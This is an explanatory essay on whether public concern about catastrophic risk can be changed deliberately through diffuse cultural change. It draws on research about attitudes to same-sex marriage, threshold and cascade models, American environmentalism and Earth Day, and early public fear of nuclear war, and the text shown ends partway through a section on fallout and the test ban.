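# Can public concern about catastrophic risk be shifted on purpose through cultural change?

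## What diffuse cultural change is and how its causes are judged

Diffuse cultural change, or a change of zeitgeist, is a shift in widely held values or concerns that spreads through many people and channels without central direction. Concern for the environment spread this way in the United States in the 1960s. Attitudes to same-sex marriage are a later example. Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* reports that 11.6 per cent of Americans thought same-sex couples should have the legal right to marry in 1988, and 59.2 per cent in 2016.

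An organised campaign with a single demand has members, a budget, somebody who can grant the demand (a legislature, a court or a company) and usually a day when everyone can see whether it won. Diffuse cultural change has no such day, and nobody can grant it. In practice the two overlap. Lawyers and lobbyists spent years pressing for a single demand, same-sex marriage, while Americans' attitudes towards gay people were also changing in ways the campaign hadn't organised.

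Nobody directs such changes, so it is unclear whether anybody could. In *The Mechanics of Moral Change* (2020), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher asks the general question, "Can we plan for and anticipate future moral revolutions?" A narrower version concerns catastrophic and existential risk. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill or ruin people on a global scale, and existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some people think the public cares far too little about both and would like to change that on purpose.

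"Cares" can mean four things, and one can change without the others. Concern is how serious people say a risk is when asked about it. Salience is how much they think about the risk unprompted, for example when a pollster asks them to name the most important problem facing the country. A person can call nuclear war a very serious danger on a questionnaire and never think of it when answering the open question. Values are more fundamental, and Danaher defines them as beliefs about what is good or bad, separate from the rules of conduct that people usually derive from them. Policy is what governments do, and a government can act on a danger that few voters think about or ignore one that frightens most of them. A trigger event (an accident, discovery, war or crisis that draws sudden public attention to a risk) may raise salience for some months without changing values or policy. A claim that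 a campaign worked therefore means little unless it specifies which of the four changed.

### Sorting the causes

*How Tractable is Changing the Course of History?* (Harris, 2019) uses historical evidence to examine how far a small group of thoughtful people can deliberately push events in the direction they intend. Jamie Harris was then a researcher at the Sentience Institute, which studies how people come to take the interests of more kinds of beings into account. He distinguished this deliberate influence from three other sources of change. The first is long-term trends, such as economic growth, which work slowly and indirectly. The second is luck, such as rain on a particular day or traffic that makes someone miss a meeting. The third is deliberate decisions that outsiders can hardly influence, such as what a powerful politician settles in conversation with a single adviser. Harris uses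 "contingency" for the second and third together.

The division is useful because the lessons of an event depend on which kind of cause mattered most. If rising prosperity made people care about clean rivers, campaigners mostly benefited from a change already under way, and anyone who copies their methods in a poorer decade should expect less. If contingency mattered most, the outcome could have been different, but nobody could have planned it.

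Harris examined four cases. He thought the outbreak of the First World War was the most open to chance, since a failed assassination at Sarajevo or different negotiations in July 1914 could plausibly have prevented it. Some kind of radical change in eighteenth-century France seemed much harder to avoid, given the state's debts and institutions, though the Revolution could have taken many paths. Harris doubted that the industrial revolution depended much on contingency, but he found signs that particular writers mattered in American environmentalism. He concluded that small groups can influence the course of history "to a significant degree", though contingency and slow trends both limit what they can do.

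The review shifted the views of Harris and its editor, Jacy Reese, slightly and in opposite directions, and these shifts are at least as informative as its verdict. Harris came to think that contingency matters more than he had supposed, which is a reason to doubt that cultural change can be planned. He already gave long-term trends a good deal of weight, and that hardly changed. Reese moved slightly towards thinking that history can be steered, because historians agreed less than he had expected that events such as the First World War were inevitable, and because the success rates of social movements were a little higher than he had expected.

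There are reasons not to rely heavily on the verdict. The institute advocates for animals, and its work would have much less purpose if nobody could steer history. Harris relied on summaries and literature reviews. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Some history topics it might be very valuable to investigate*, he said that he had not been very systematic and estimated that the work had taken about a month. His four causes are best used as questions to ask about each case.

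### The missing comparison

Ideally, we would know the counterfactual effect of an action in each case, meaning the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it, including how much sooner something happened. If another author would have written a similar book a few years after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, Carson's counterfactual effect on environmentalism was those few years, plus whatever her book did better.

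Historians seldom quantify this. Harris noticed that in the vast literature on 1914 they rarely ask directly whether the war would have come without a given person, group or event, and instead discuss "causes" and "contingency" in general terms. He says little about why, but part of the reason must be that archives record what people did and intended, and historians cannot observe a Europe in which the assassin missed. They can show that an act was among the events that led to an outcome without being able to show that the outcome depended on it. Historians also share no theory that could fill this gap, and opinion on 1914 has moved from shared blame in the 1920s to German guilt in the 1960s and partly back again. When one follows the citations, many confident claims that a book or a march changed everything turn out to rest on the order of events and an anecdote or two.

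A companion post on method from the Sentience Institute gives two remedies: comparing regions and discussing counterfactuals explicitly. A stronger remedy is the natural experiment, a study that uses chance differences in who was exposed to something to estimate its effect. Harris describes one in which the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared 59 successful assassinations of national leaders with 239 failed attempts. Once a bullet has been fired, whether it hits is close to chance, so the failed attempts show roughly what would have happened if the leaders who were killed had lived. The comparison indicated that killing a leader can have substantial effects. Diffuse changes rarely allow such a clean comparison, because a mood that reaches everybody leaves no unexposed group.

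Estimates of how often movements succeed also depend on which cases get studied. People write histories of movements that succeeded, or that grew large enough for their failure to be noticed. The sociologist William Gamson tried to correct for this by assembling a representative collection of 53 American groups that challenged some part of the status quo between 1800 and 1945. By his criteria, 26 of them (49 per cent) won new advantages for the people they represented, and 22 collapsed without gaining anything. But as Harris points out, a group had to reach a certain size to enter the collection, and including the many tiny ones would lower the success rate. Later reviews of published research depend on similar choices. Paul Burstein and April Linton found that 31 per cent of the interest groups and movement organisations in the articles they examined had a substantial effect on policy. Katrin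 Uba, partly replicating their work, found a direct effect in 51.6 per cent of her 244 cases, which included political parties.

All of these figures count policy and concessions, not changes in people's values. They still bear on diffuse change, because movements seem to need it. Edwin Amenta and colleagues reviewed 50 findings of a positive movement effect and judged that 47 of the effects also depended on something else, such as political allies or a sympathetic public. A reanalysis of ecology, anti-nuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland found no policy area in which mobilisation alone had triggered a change. A favourable climate of opinion therefore helps a campaign a great deal, but it is much less clear that campaigns can produce one.

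William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism (a movement of people who look for the most useful ways to do good), suggested to Harris that a better way to choose cases is to look for times when people knew what they wanted to change, then find out whether they succeeded. This method would include failed attempts as well as successful ones. At the same workshop Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, suggested that people have more scope to deliberately influence the aftermath of great events than to cause them. If he is right, much depends on who is ready when a trigger event comes.

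### Whose minds change

A population's average view can change through cohort replacement, in which older generations die and younger ones with different views take their place, or through within-person change, in which living people change their minds. The difference matters to anyone trying to shift views on purpose. Cohort replacement takes decades, and efforts to use it would naturally focus on the young, whereas within-person change can happen in a few years and among people who already vote.

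Research on same-sex marriage shows how to distinguish the effect of cohort replacement from that of people changing their minds. Dawn Michelle Baunach, a sociologist at Georgia State University, told KCUR (2013), a public radio station, that 72 per cent of Americans disapproved of same-sex marriage in 1988 and that disapproval had fallen by almost half by 2010. In her decomposition of the trend, published in 2012, cohort replacement accounted for only about a third of the change. Most of the rest came from people changing their minds.

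Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied the same kind of arithmetic to a longer series. They used the General Social Survey, a large repeated survey of American adults, and a question about sexual relations between adults of the same sex, since the survey did not ask about marriage until the late 1980s. Let $y$ be 1 if a respondent answers "not wrong at all" and 0 otherwise, and fit a straight line to both the year of the survey and the respondent's year of birth:

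$$y = a + b_1 \cdot \text{survey year} + b_2 \cdot \text{birth year}$$

The coefficient $b_1$ is the yearly change among people born in the same year. Multiplying it by the number of years between the first and last surveys gives the change within cohorts. The coefficient $b_2$ is the difference between people born one year apart. Multiplying it by the change in average birth year between the first and last surveys gives cohort replacement.

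Acceptance rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. In percentage points, the change divides as follows. The totals marked "about" follow from the shares that Kranjac and Wagmiller report. (Their text also gives the whole rise as 37.0 points, which cannot be right on their own figures.)

| Period | Total change | Within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | 3.5 | −4.6 | 4.8 |
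| 1991–2002 | about 17 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | about 27 | 21.0 | 8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | about 47 | 27.2 | 17.4 |

The columns do not add up exactly because the method fits straight lines to a curved trend. Up to 1991 overall opinion seemed not to move, because more tolerant cohorts were arriving while existing ones were growing slightly less tolerant. After that, cohort replacement continued at a moderate pace, but opinion changed quickly because of change within cohorts, which rose to about 1.3 points a year after 2002. Pew Research Center surveys, cited in The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes*, also show change within cohorts. Between 2003 and 2013 support for same-sex marriage rose from 17 to 31 per cent among Americans born from 1928 to 1945, and from 51 to 70 per cent among those born after 1980.

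The method has a known weakness. Age, period and birth cohort may each affect opinion, but Vaisey (2023) notes in *Cohorts and Cultural Change* that there are only two independent variables from which to estimate the three effects, because the year and a person's birth year determine their age. Some of what looks like replacement or conversion may therefore be ageing. Replacement also depends partly on who the newcomers are. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for changes in education, religious attendance, political views and other features of the population, the replacement effect over the whole period fell by 46 per cent.

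A decomposition also does not show why people changed their minds. *The Society Pages* reports that about a third of the people who told Pew they had changed their minds attributed this to knowing someone gay, and about a quarter to growing older, becoming more open or thinking about it more. But people are not always good judges of their own reasons. Kranjac and Wagmiller discuss the framing of the issue as one of civil rights and the growing number of openly gay people in public life, but say they cannot claim that either caused the change.

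### How settled adults are

This case should not be treated as typical. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey, using answers that the same people gave three times over four years within the period 2006 to 2014. They compared two models of how adults' views change. In one, something changes a person's view and the new view lasts. In the other, the person has a settled disposition and their answers vary around it.

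If people update, their second answer should predict their answer at the third interview better than their first does, whereas if they wobble, both should predict it equally well. Of 2,259 people asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all of that were wobble, about half of them, 129, would give the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The difference of about 18 people, less than one per cent of the sample, is the only sign of lasting change.

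Most questions followed this pattern. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions, about 40 per cent. For most of the others, they estimated that under one per cent of the population made a lasting change over two years. On several questions, they found lasting change only among people under about 30. An extension of the test to more than 500 questions gave stronger evidence of the same pattern.

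Gay rights was the exception, with all six questions on it showing updating. Kiley and Vaisey link this to the prominence of the issue and to a shift among political leaders, including President Obama, who came out in favour of same-sex marriage during those years. Signals from politicians and other prominent people about what to think on an issue are called elite cues. Similar trends can have different causes. Opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted a good deal in recent years, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating there and concluded that cohort replacement accounted for most of the change.

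The test cannot detect a perfectly uniform cultural change, which is close to the kind of change at issue here. If a shock moves everybody's answer the same way by the same amount, the model's constant term absorbs it and the shift does not register as updating. Four years is also a short time in an adult life. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six long-running panels, argues that people are imprinted early but can still change lastingly, for instance after major life transitions.

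Concern about a risk may also be easier to move than the views on family, race and sex that make up much of the survey. Some of the questions with the most updating were about things that had themselves changed. The clearest case is confidence in the executive branch, which showed lasting change in the panel during which the president changed. A new weapon or a bad accident changes what a question about danger refers to in much the same way, though this is an inference, as Kiley and Vaisey did not test questions about catastrophe. If it holds, a change in concern is weak evidence of a change in values, because people may be applying the same values to a world that looks more dangerous.

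### Thresholds and hidden opinions

Whether people are willing to say or do something often depends on how many others are already doing it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that the person would have to see join first. An instigator, who would riot even if no one else had joined, has a threshold of zero.

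Each of 100 people in a square will join a riot once they see a certain number of rioters, and these thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0, the instigator, starts. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and the rest join in turn until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would riot alone, because everyone else would need to see at least two rioters before joining.

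The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. No opinion poll could detect the difference, yet one crowd riots and in the other a single person makes trouble. To forecast the outcome, someone would need to know the whole distribution of thresholds, especially at the low end, and people may not know their own. The lessons that campaigners like to draw afterwards are also unreliable, because the instigator did exactly the same thing in both crowds.

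Granovetter's example is fragile by construction, though, because at every step exactly as many people have joined as the next person requires. If the person with threshold 1 had become a second instigator instead, the riot would still have reached all 100 people, and a population with more early joiners than it needs can survive a gap or two in the thresholds. Such models are also hard to use as explanations. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, criticised their popularity in the debate over the Arab Spring uprisings. Since nobody observes the thresholds beforehand, a cascade model can explain an uprising after it has happened, but it could have explained the absence of an uprising equally well.

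In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran argued that people hide opinions that could hurt them socially and express the ones others expect, which he called preference falsification. Everyone then overestimates how many people sincerely hold the expected opinion. Private opinion can change a great deal before public opinion does. When enough people speak up, speaking becomes less risky for the rest, and a change that had been under way for years seems to happen within a month. Kuran applied the idea to the fall of the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. Preference falsification makes causes harder to judge, because whoever spoke just before the change gets credit for converting people who may already have agreed and only been waiting for others to speak up.

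Damon Centola and colleagues tested a related idea in a 2018 experiment. They formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, software paired members at random and showed both partners a photograph of a face. Each partner typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who stuck to a different name, and varied the size of this committed minority from group to group. The confederates generally overturned the convention when they made up about a quarter of the group or more, and failed when they made up less.

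The experiment does not justify the common practice of quoting 25 per cent as a constant of society. The players had no attachment to either name and nothing at stake except the money they earned by agreeing. People are not paid to match a stranger's opinion about pandemics, and many have reasons to keep their own. Everyone in a group could also meet everyone else, which is not true of a country. A more modest finding does carry over. Under some conditions, a committed minority can make no visible progress until it wins, so a lack of visible progress is poor evidence that an effort is failing.

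### Whether to try

One response to this unpredictability is to try several things at once. MacAskill proposed this in 2022, in a debate among effective altruists over whether to talk to the public about existential risk or about longtermism, the view that the long-term future deserves much more moral attention. He thought it very hard to work out by reasoning alone which message would do best, since the answer depends on the listener and the setting. He suggested that people put out a range of messages they believe, see which ones catch on, and develop those in ways they can endorse. He was wary of promoting anything other than what one fundamentally cares about, or a weaker version of it. One participant disliked his word for these messages, "memes", because it suggested tricking people into a belief rather than persuading them.

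The economist Robin Hanson raises a more basic objection in *Our Slapdash Cultural Change*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that a handful of writers, academics and other articulate people start most shifts in norms, and that they succeed because they are persuasive, which has little to do with being right. Such a person spends perhaps a few hundred hours on a proposal that may reshape the lives of millions. By the time anyone can see the consequences, the new norm has spread and become hard to change. Hanson sees no equivalent of a product recall for a faulty norm, and no institution with the job of learning from the mistake. In *Four Awakenings* he adds that promoting better values may be only a temporary fix if the process by which values change is broken.

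Hanson offers no data for the figure of a few hundred hours, or for the claim that persuasiveness and validity are only weakly related. A reader commented under the first essay that audiences adopt a new norm only if it makes sense to them too. That is a kind of check, but it applies when people adopt a norm, and Hanson's complaint is mostly about what happens afterwards. MacAskill's proposal includes feedback on which messages catch on, but this measures appeal, and a false alarm can have a lot of appeal. His requirement that people spread only what they believe rules out deliberate falsehoods, but it doesn't help when people are sincerely wrong.

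## Environmental concern in the United States, 1962 to the 1970s

In 1962 the marine biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, a best seller about the damage that pesticides were doing to wildlife and might be doing to people. In *Give Earth a Chance*, the historian Adam Rome (2003) describes how women's organisations turned the book into pamphlets and used it to lobby politicians. President Kennedy told his science advisers to report on pesticides, and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, signed almost 300 measures on conservation and beautification. In January 1969 a Union Oil well leaked off Santa Barbara, California, and pictures of oil-covered beaches angered people across the country. On 22 April 1970 about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, a day of teach-ins, clean-ups and marches.

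Federal policy changed almost as fast. In 1960 President Eisenhower had vetoed a clean-water act, calling water pollution "a uniquely local blight". Richard Nixon left the environment to the Democrats when he ran for president that year, but he began 1970 by signing the National Environmental Policy Act. He created the Environmental Protection Agency by executive order, and at the end of the year he accepted a revision of the Clean Air Act that went much further than Johnson's laws in making businesses cut pollution. Earth Day cannot have caused the National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed months earlier. Preparations for Earth Day may have helped, since they were under way by late 1969 and the big weekly magazines were soon printing special sections on the environment.

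### How much changed

The Sierra Club, a conservation group founded in 1892, had 7,000 members in 1950. Rome reports that its membership doubled in the 1950s, doubled again between 1960 and 1965 and then tripled by 1970, which implies roughly 84,000 members. The number of magazine articles on the environment rose a little in the mid-1950s, probably because of a Sierra Club campaign against a dam, and then fell back. It climbed again after 1960, and by the late 1960s it was more than 300 per cent above its late-1950s level.

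Neither series measures what ordinary people thought. Even 84,000 members were a tiny part of the population, and the magazine count reflects editors' choices. The polls that Harris cites cover the general public but come much later. In 1990, 63 per cent of Americans said they supported Earth Day and 3 per cent opposed it, and in a 1991 survey 90 per cent called themselves environmentalists, at least weakly. Concern was very widespread by then, but these polls cannot show how quickly it spread in the 1960s.

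### Rival explanations

Harris reproduces a list of causes from the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Angela Mertig. The activist culture of the 1960s encouraged people, especially the young, to take direct action. Scientists learned more about problems such as smog, and the media reported on them and on accidents such as the Santa Barbara oil spill. More people spent their free time outdoors, where they saw the damage. Older conservation groups took up a wider range of issues, with substantial support from foundations. Dunlap and Mertig thought perhaps the most fundamental cause was that postwar growth had made many Americans comfortable enough to care less about possessions and more about the quality of life.

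Other historians stress new hazards. Atomic energy, synthetic pesticides and much larger power stations and mines did kinds of damage that earlier generations had not faced.

Rome accepts that affluence, new hazards and the spread of ideas from ecology mattered, but he argues that they explain only why the movement arose after the Second World War. They don't explain why it arose in the 1960s rather than in 1955, when Americans were already prosperous and their rivers were already dirty.

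The explanation from affluence faces a second objection. The historian Ramachandra Guha, whom Harris cites, pointed to five cases of "poor people's environmentalism" outside the United States. These show that people need not be rich to defend their environment, but not that wealth was unimportant in America, where the typical activist was a comfortable suburbanite. Uekoetter (2011), in *Consigning Environmentalism to History?*, also notes that the German movement flourished in the 1970s, after the long boom had ended and after deep economic shocks. Germans were still far richer than their parents, so a defender of the affluence explanation could reply that the level of wealth matters and its growth does not. But that would make affluence even less useful for explaining when a movement starts.

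Rome attributes the timing to three groups, and for most people in each group, the environment was never the main concern.

Liberal intellectuals were the first to act. In the mid-1950s the historian Arthur Schlesinger and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith were looking for something the Democrats could offer a country that had become rich. They argued that government should improve people's quality of life, and that private spending had grown much faster than public services. Neither was a noted conservationist, but pollution suited their argument because people cannot buy clean air for themselves. In *The Affluent Society*, a best seller in 1958, Galbraith described a family driving an air-conditioned car through ugly cities to picnic beside a polluted stream. Both men advised Kennedy, and Johnson's speechwriters later took up their ideas.

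Middle-class women did much of the local work. The League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, began campaigning on water in 1956. To win support for a sewage plant in Idaho Falls, its members put flyers on every restaurant menu in town and persuaded milkmen to deliver leaflets. In New York, Hazel Henderson handed out leaflets to other mothers in the park and built a clean-air group of more than 20,000 members, about three-quarters of them women. Many of these activists lived in new suburbs, where septic tanks often failed and builders were bulldozing the woods their children played in. They presented the cause as an extension of looking after a home.

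Students were the last group to take up the environment. The 1962 manifesto of Students for a Democratic Society, the leading radical student group, hardly mentioned it, and in 1970 many radicals still thought it a distraction from social justice. Hippies had taken it up sooner. The Santa Barbara oil spill and the army's use of defoliants in Vietnam changed some radicals' minds. So did a fight in Berkeley in 1969 over a vacant university lot that residents had planted as a park. A young man died in that fight after the university called in the National Guard.

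This explains the timing better than affluence does, but it doesn't explain why three such different groups took up the same issue within fifteen years. Part of the reason must be that the damage was getting worse and occurring closer to where people lived.

### What anyone could have steered

Nobody could have arranged postwar prosperity or the growth of outdoor recreation for the sake of the environment, and the new hazards were side effects of things that governments and companies wanted. People built the activist culture deliberately, but they did so to fight for civil rights or against the Vietnam War, and environmentalists borrowed it. Campaigners could give reporters something to cover, but they could not have planned an oil spill.

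Foundation grants are the easiest item on the list to steer, because somebody decides whether to make each one, but they may not have been decisive. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that environmentalism grew mostly through many small funders, unlike free-market economics or the conservative legal movement, which relied on a few large ones. He calls his work on this case quick and impressionistic.

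Schlesinger and Galbraith are the best example of deliberate influence in Rome's account. They held no elected office, they wanted to change what the Democratic Party stood for, and their argument reappears in Kennedy's campaign and Johnson's speeches. But their aim was a larger public sector, and the environment was one of several examples of why it was needed. They were responding to voters who were already complaining about smog and detergent foam coming out of their taps. They had more power to shape the party's response to this discontent than to create it.

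### Whether Carson caused it

Historians disagree about most of these causes, but Harris observes that they are unusually united on the importance of *Silent Spring*. They cite the book's popularity and the changes in attitudes and law that followed within a few years.

That order of events looks less impressive given what came before. Magazine coverage began its steep rise after 1960. When the book appeared, the League of Women Voters had been campaigning on water for six years. Governor Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin had centred his 1960 re-election campaign on conservation, and tens of thousands of women had gone on strike in 1961, largely over fallout from nuclear tests. Carson's readers were already uneasy. The rhetorician Craig Waddell offered two hypotheses for the book's impact, its apocalyptic message and its appeal to concerns people already had. The second would mean that the impact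 depended in good part on her audience.

Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that Carson plausibly brought forward both pesticide regulation and modern environmentalism in America by one to ten years. Harris agrees that *Silent Spring* was a catalyst but thinks ten years is unlikely, and he seems right. A ten-year delay would mean that without the book, the United States would have reached its 1970 level of concern only in about 1980, despite the smog, the Santa Barbara spill, Johnson's legislation and a generation of students looking for causes, none of which depended much on Carson.

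Another author might have done just as well as Carson. Harris lists reasons to doubt this: she could summarise a mass of research, wrote engagingly, had influential allies and defended herself well against critics. But he concedes that these explanations are hard to test and don't rule out a substitute.

It is easier to believe that Carson brought pesticide regulation forward by several years than that she did the same for the whole environmental movement. Other writers could have filled her role on pollution in general, and some had published before her. Galbraith had reached a mass audience in 1958, and the popular social critic Vance Packard attacked pollution and sprawl in *The Waste Makers* in 1960. It is harder to name anyone who was about to do what Carson did on pesticides, and officials responded directly to her book.

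### A central call and local control

Earth Day was more clearly deliberate. In 1969 Nelson, by then a senator, proposed a nationwide teach-in on the environment. He hired Denis Hayes to run it. Hayes was a 25-year-old former student president at Stanford whose influences included Carson and Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*. In The Daily Climate's *Earth Day 1970*, Hayes recalls flying to Washington for a courtesy interview that was scheduled for fifteen minutes and lasted more than two hours. He left with the job of organising Boston, and a few days later the senator's chief of staff called to ask whether he would organise the whole country.

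The organisers chose 22 April carefully. It was a Wednesday without major competing events, late enough in spring for decent weather, and for most students it fell between spring break and the end of the school year (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2023, *Every Day Is Earth Day*). Hayes's office then left most decisions to local communities, sending information and materials when people asked for them. In Albion, Michigan, a geology student led residents in cleaning up a stretch of river, and students held a mass can-smashing and sold the aluminium for scrap. In San Francisco, protesters poured oil into a reflecting pool at the headquarters of Standard Oil of California.

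Earth Day in 1970 had at least 12,000 events, most of them organised by teenagers and people in their twenties, according to Rome in the University at Buffalo's *Earth Day in 1970* (2020). The large environmental groups did little to promote the day. Rome writes in *The Genius of Earth Day* that commentators began to speak of "the environmental movement" only in the run-up to it.

Loose control made it harder to achieve a precise aim. Hayes and his staff hoped to start a radical movement that would change the direction of American society, but instead they got enormous participation, a burst of media coverage and a set of pollution laws. The decentralised approach also relied on people who were ready to respond. Student environmental groups had multiplied in the autumn of 1969, and local women's groups had years of experience. Rome calls the demonstrations "as much a culmination as a beginning",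 and the same appeal in 1960 would presumably have drawn far fewer people.

### The weather on 22 April 1970

It is hard to tell whether Earth Day changed anyone, because the towns with the best events were probably the ones that already cared most. The economists Daniel Hungerman and Vivek Moorthy addressed this problem with a natural experiment. Rain keeps people at home, and whether it rained in a county on Earth Day should be unrelated to how much its residents already cared about the environment. If rainy counties turned out differently from dry ones years later, Earth Day is a likely reason.

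In simplified form, their equation for the attitude $y$ of person $i$ in community $c$ in year $t$ is:

$$y_{ict} = \alpha + \phi\,(r_c - \bar{r}_c) + \text{controls} + \text{region} + \text{year} + e_{ict}$$

Here $r_c$ is the precipitation in the community on 22 April 1970 and $\bar{r}_c$ is its average on that date from 1968 to 1990, so the difference measures how much wetter than usual the day was. The coefficient $\phi$ is the effect they estimated, and $e_{ict}$ is noise. The data on attitudes come from the General Social Survey of 1977 to 1993, which asked whether the country was spending too little (scored 1), about the right amount (2) or too much (3) on the environment.

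Among people who were under 20 on Earth Day, an extra 4 millimetres of rain that day (about one standard deviation) raised opposition to environmental spending by 0.08 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on the three-point scale. Hungerman and Moorthy compare the effect of one millimetre to that of growing a year older. The effect was strongest among people who were of school age at the time, and only marginally significant across all ages. This fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that lasting changes of view are more common among the young.

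Counties with more rain on Earth Day also had more carbon monoxide in the air over the next two decades. One standard deviation of rain, about 2.5 millimetres in this sample, was associated with an extra 0.115 parts per million, about 4 per cent of the general decline over the period. In the 1980s, the wetter counties had more babies with congenital abnormalities. Ten millimetres of rain raised the probability by 0.3 percentage points, compared with a usual rate of about 1 per cent.

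Hungerman and Moorthy checked these results in several ways. Rain on other days in April 1970 generally had no effect, and neither did rain on 22 April in other years, when few people marked Earth Day. Rain on 22 April 1970 was unrelated to the communities' characteristics in the 1970 census. As they had expected, they also found no effect on ozone and other pollutants that drift hundreds of miles, because local behaviour has little influence on these pollutants.

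The evidence linking rain to attendance is weaker. For 1970, Hungerman and Moorthy rely on a 1973 survey of 1,300 young adults, only 48 of whom mentioned a protest or demonstration in 1970. Four millimetres of rain reduced reported participation by a little under one percentage point, and the estimate changes with the specification. The survey may understate the effect, because many people who picked up litter on Earth Day would not have called it a demonstration.

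Even so, the later effects look too large for such a small difference in turnout. The carbon monoxide gap in 1975 was about 8 per cent of the average level. Hungerman and Moorthy calculate that if it came entirely from drivers who had been under 20 on Earth Day, those drivers would have had to cut their emissions by about a third. They find this plausible because emissions from the average car fell by 40 per cent between 1970 and 1975. But that fall came from new technology and regulation, which reached wet and dry counties alike. Rain that kept perhaps one young person in a hundred at home seems unlikely to have produced a gap of that size. Good weather may also have made events longer and better and brought more local news coverage, but that probably isn't enough to explain the gap. The figure for congenital abnormalities is even more doubtful, since it implies that a wet day in 1970 increased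 them by nearly a third.

Another weakness is that rain comes in large weather systems. Neighbouring counties got the same weather, so there were far fewer independent comparisons than counties. On Earth Day the rain fell mostly on the Northeast and the northern plains, so any other later difference between those areas and the rest of the country could be mistaken for an effect of Earth Day. Hungerman and Moorthy allowed for differences between regions and, in their analysis of births, between states. They also compared their estimates with those from rain on other April days between 1968 and 1990. In that test, the attitude result for the young held up, but the carbon monoxide result was only marginally significant.

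The finding about attitudes is the most believable of the three because the effect is modest and concentrated among people who took part at school. It doesn't measure Earth Day's total effect, though, because comparing wet and dry towns leaves out anything that reached both equally, such as television coverage or the Clean Air Act. Hayes's office could choose a date when good weather was likely, but it could not control where it rained. In the University of Notre Dame's *Study of Earth Day at 50*, he interpreted the research as showing how much chance can affect attempts to shift policy.

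### How long the concern lasted

Two years after Earth Day, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) used the environment to illustrate his "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and down with ecology*. At first only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then the media and the public discover it with alarm and expect a quick solution. Enthusiasm fades as people realise how much they would have to give up to solve it. They turn to other issues, and interest in the problem, still largely unsolved, settles at a lower level with occasional revivals. The blog Power Line, which is hostile to the environmental movement, points out that Downs expected the environmental cycle to last longer than most.

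The environmental scientist Donella Meadows thought the media kept up the excitement about the environment for almost a decade after 1970, and she later described seeing two full cycles of alarm and backlash in the coverage. Harris similarly notes that support fell and then rose again between 1970 and 2000. The organisers had planned Earth Day as a single event, and the country did not widely observe it again until 1990.

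Downs's account is compatible with Hungerman and Moorthy's results, although they present the two as opposites. Downs was writing about attention, which is close to salience, while the General Social Survey question measures something nearer to concern. Across the surveys from 1977 to 1993, 62 per cent of respondents said the country was spending too little on the environment, including in years when the environment was far from the top of the news. A difference between wet and dry towns could also persist while interest declined in both.

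## Fear of nuclear war, 1945 to the present

Fear of nuclear war has risen and fallen several times in the United States since 1945. *From Activism to Apathy*, by the historian Paul Boyer (1984), describes cycles of activism and apparent passivity. During the longest quiet period, from 1963 to the late 1970s, both superpowers were building better weapons, so public concern evidently did not follow the danger. Several groups set out to frighten the public, and researchers interviewed people before and after one of these attempts.

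### The scientists' campaign

Within months of the bombing of Hiroshima, some of the scientists who had built the bomb were campaigning for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States and for international control. In 1946 the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists brought together physicists who had supported President Truman's decision to use the bomb and the few who had opposed it. According to The Wilson Quarterly, the committee aimed to "arouse the American people to an understanding of the unprecedented crisis" that the physicists' discoveries had caused.

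Some scientists deliberately used fear to persuade the public, and said so. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, told readers of *Collier's* magazine in January 1946 that he was writing to frighten them and was frightened himself. They argued that there was no defence against the bomb and that its secret could not be kept for long, so anyone who understood what it could do would have to support international control.

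The campaign achieved half of its aims. Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on international control, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Fear then helped the other side of the argument just as much, because frightened voters might want the United States to have more bombs than the Soviet Union.

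The public took in only part of the scientists' message. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 surveys and experiments going back to 1945. From 1946 onwards, between 63 and 79 per cent of Americans expected any further major war to be nuclear. But despite years of warnings, 68 per cent in the early 1950s still thought the armed forces would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage, and only about 40 per cent of people in that decade rated their own chances of survival as poor. By 1983 about 70 per cent rated their chances as poor, but the arrival of hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles could account for the whole rise.

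### Fallout and the test ban

Hydrogen bomb tests set off the next wave of fear. In 1954 a series of American tests in the Pacific spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, began to show up in wheat and milk, which meant that fallout was reaching children even without a nuclear war.

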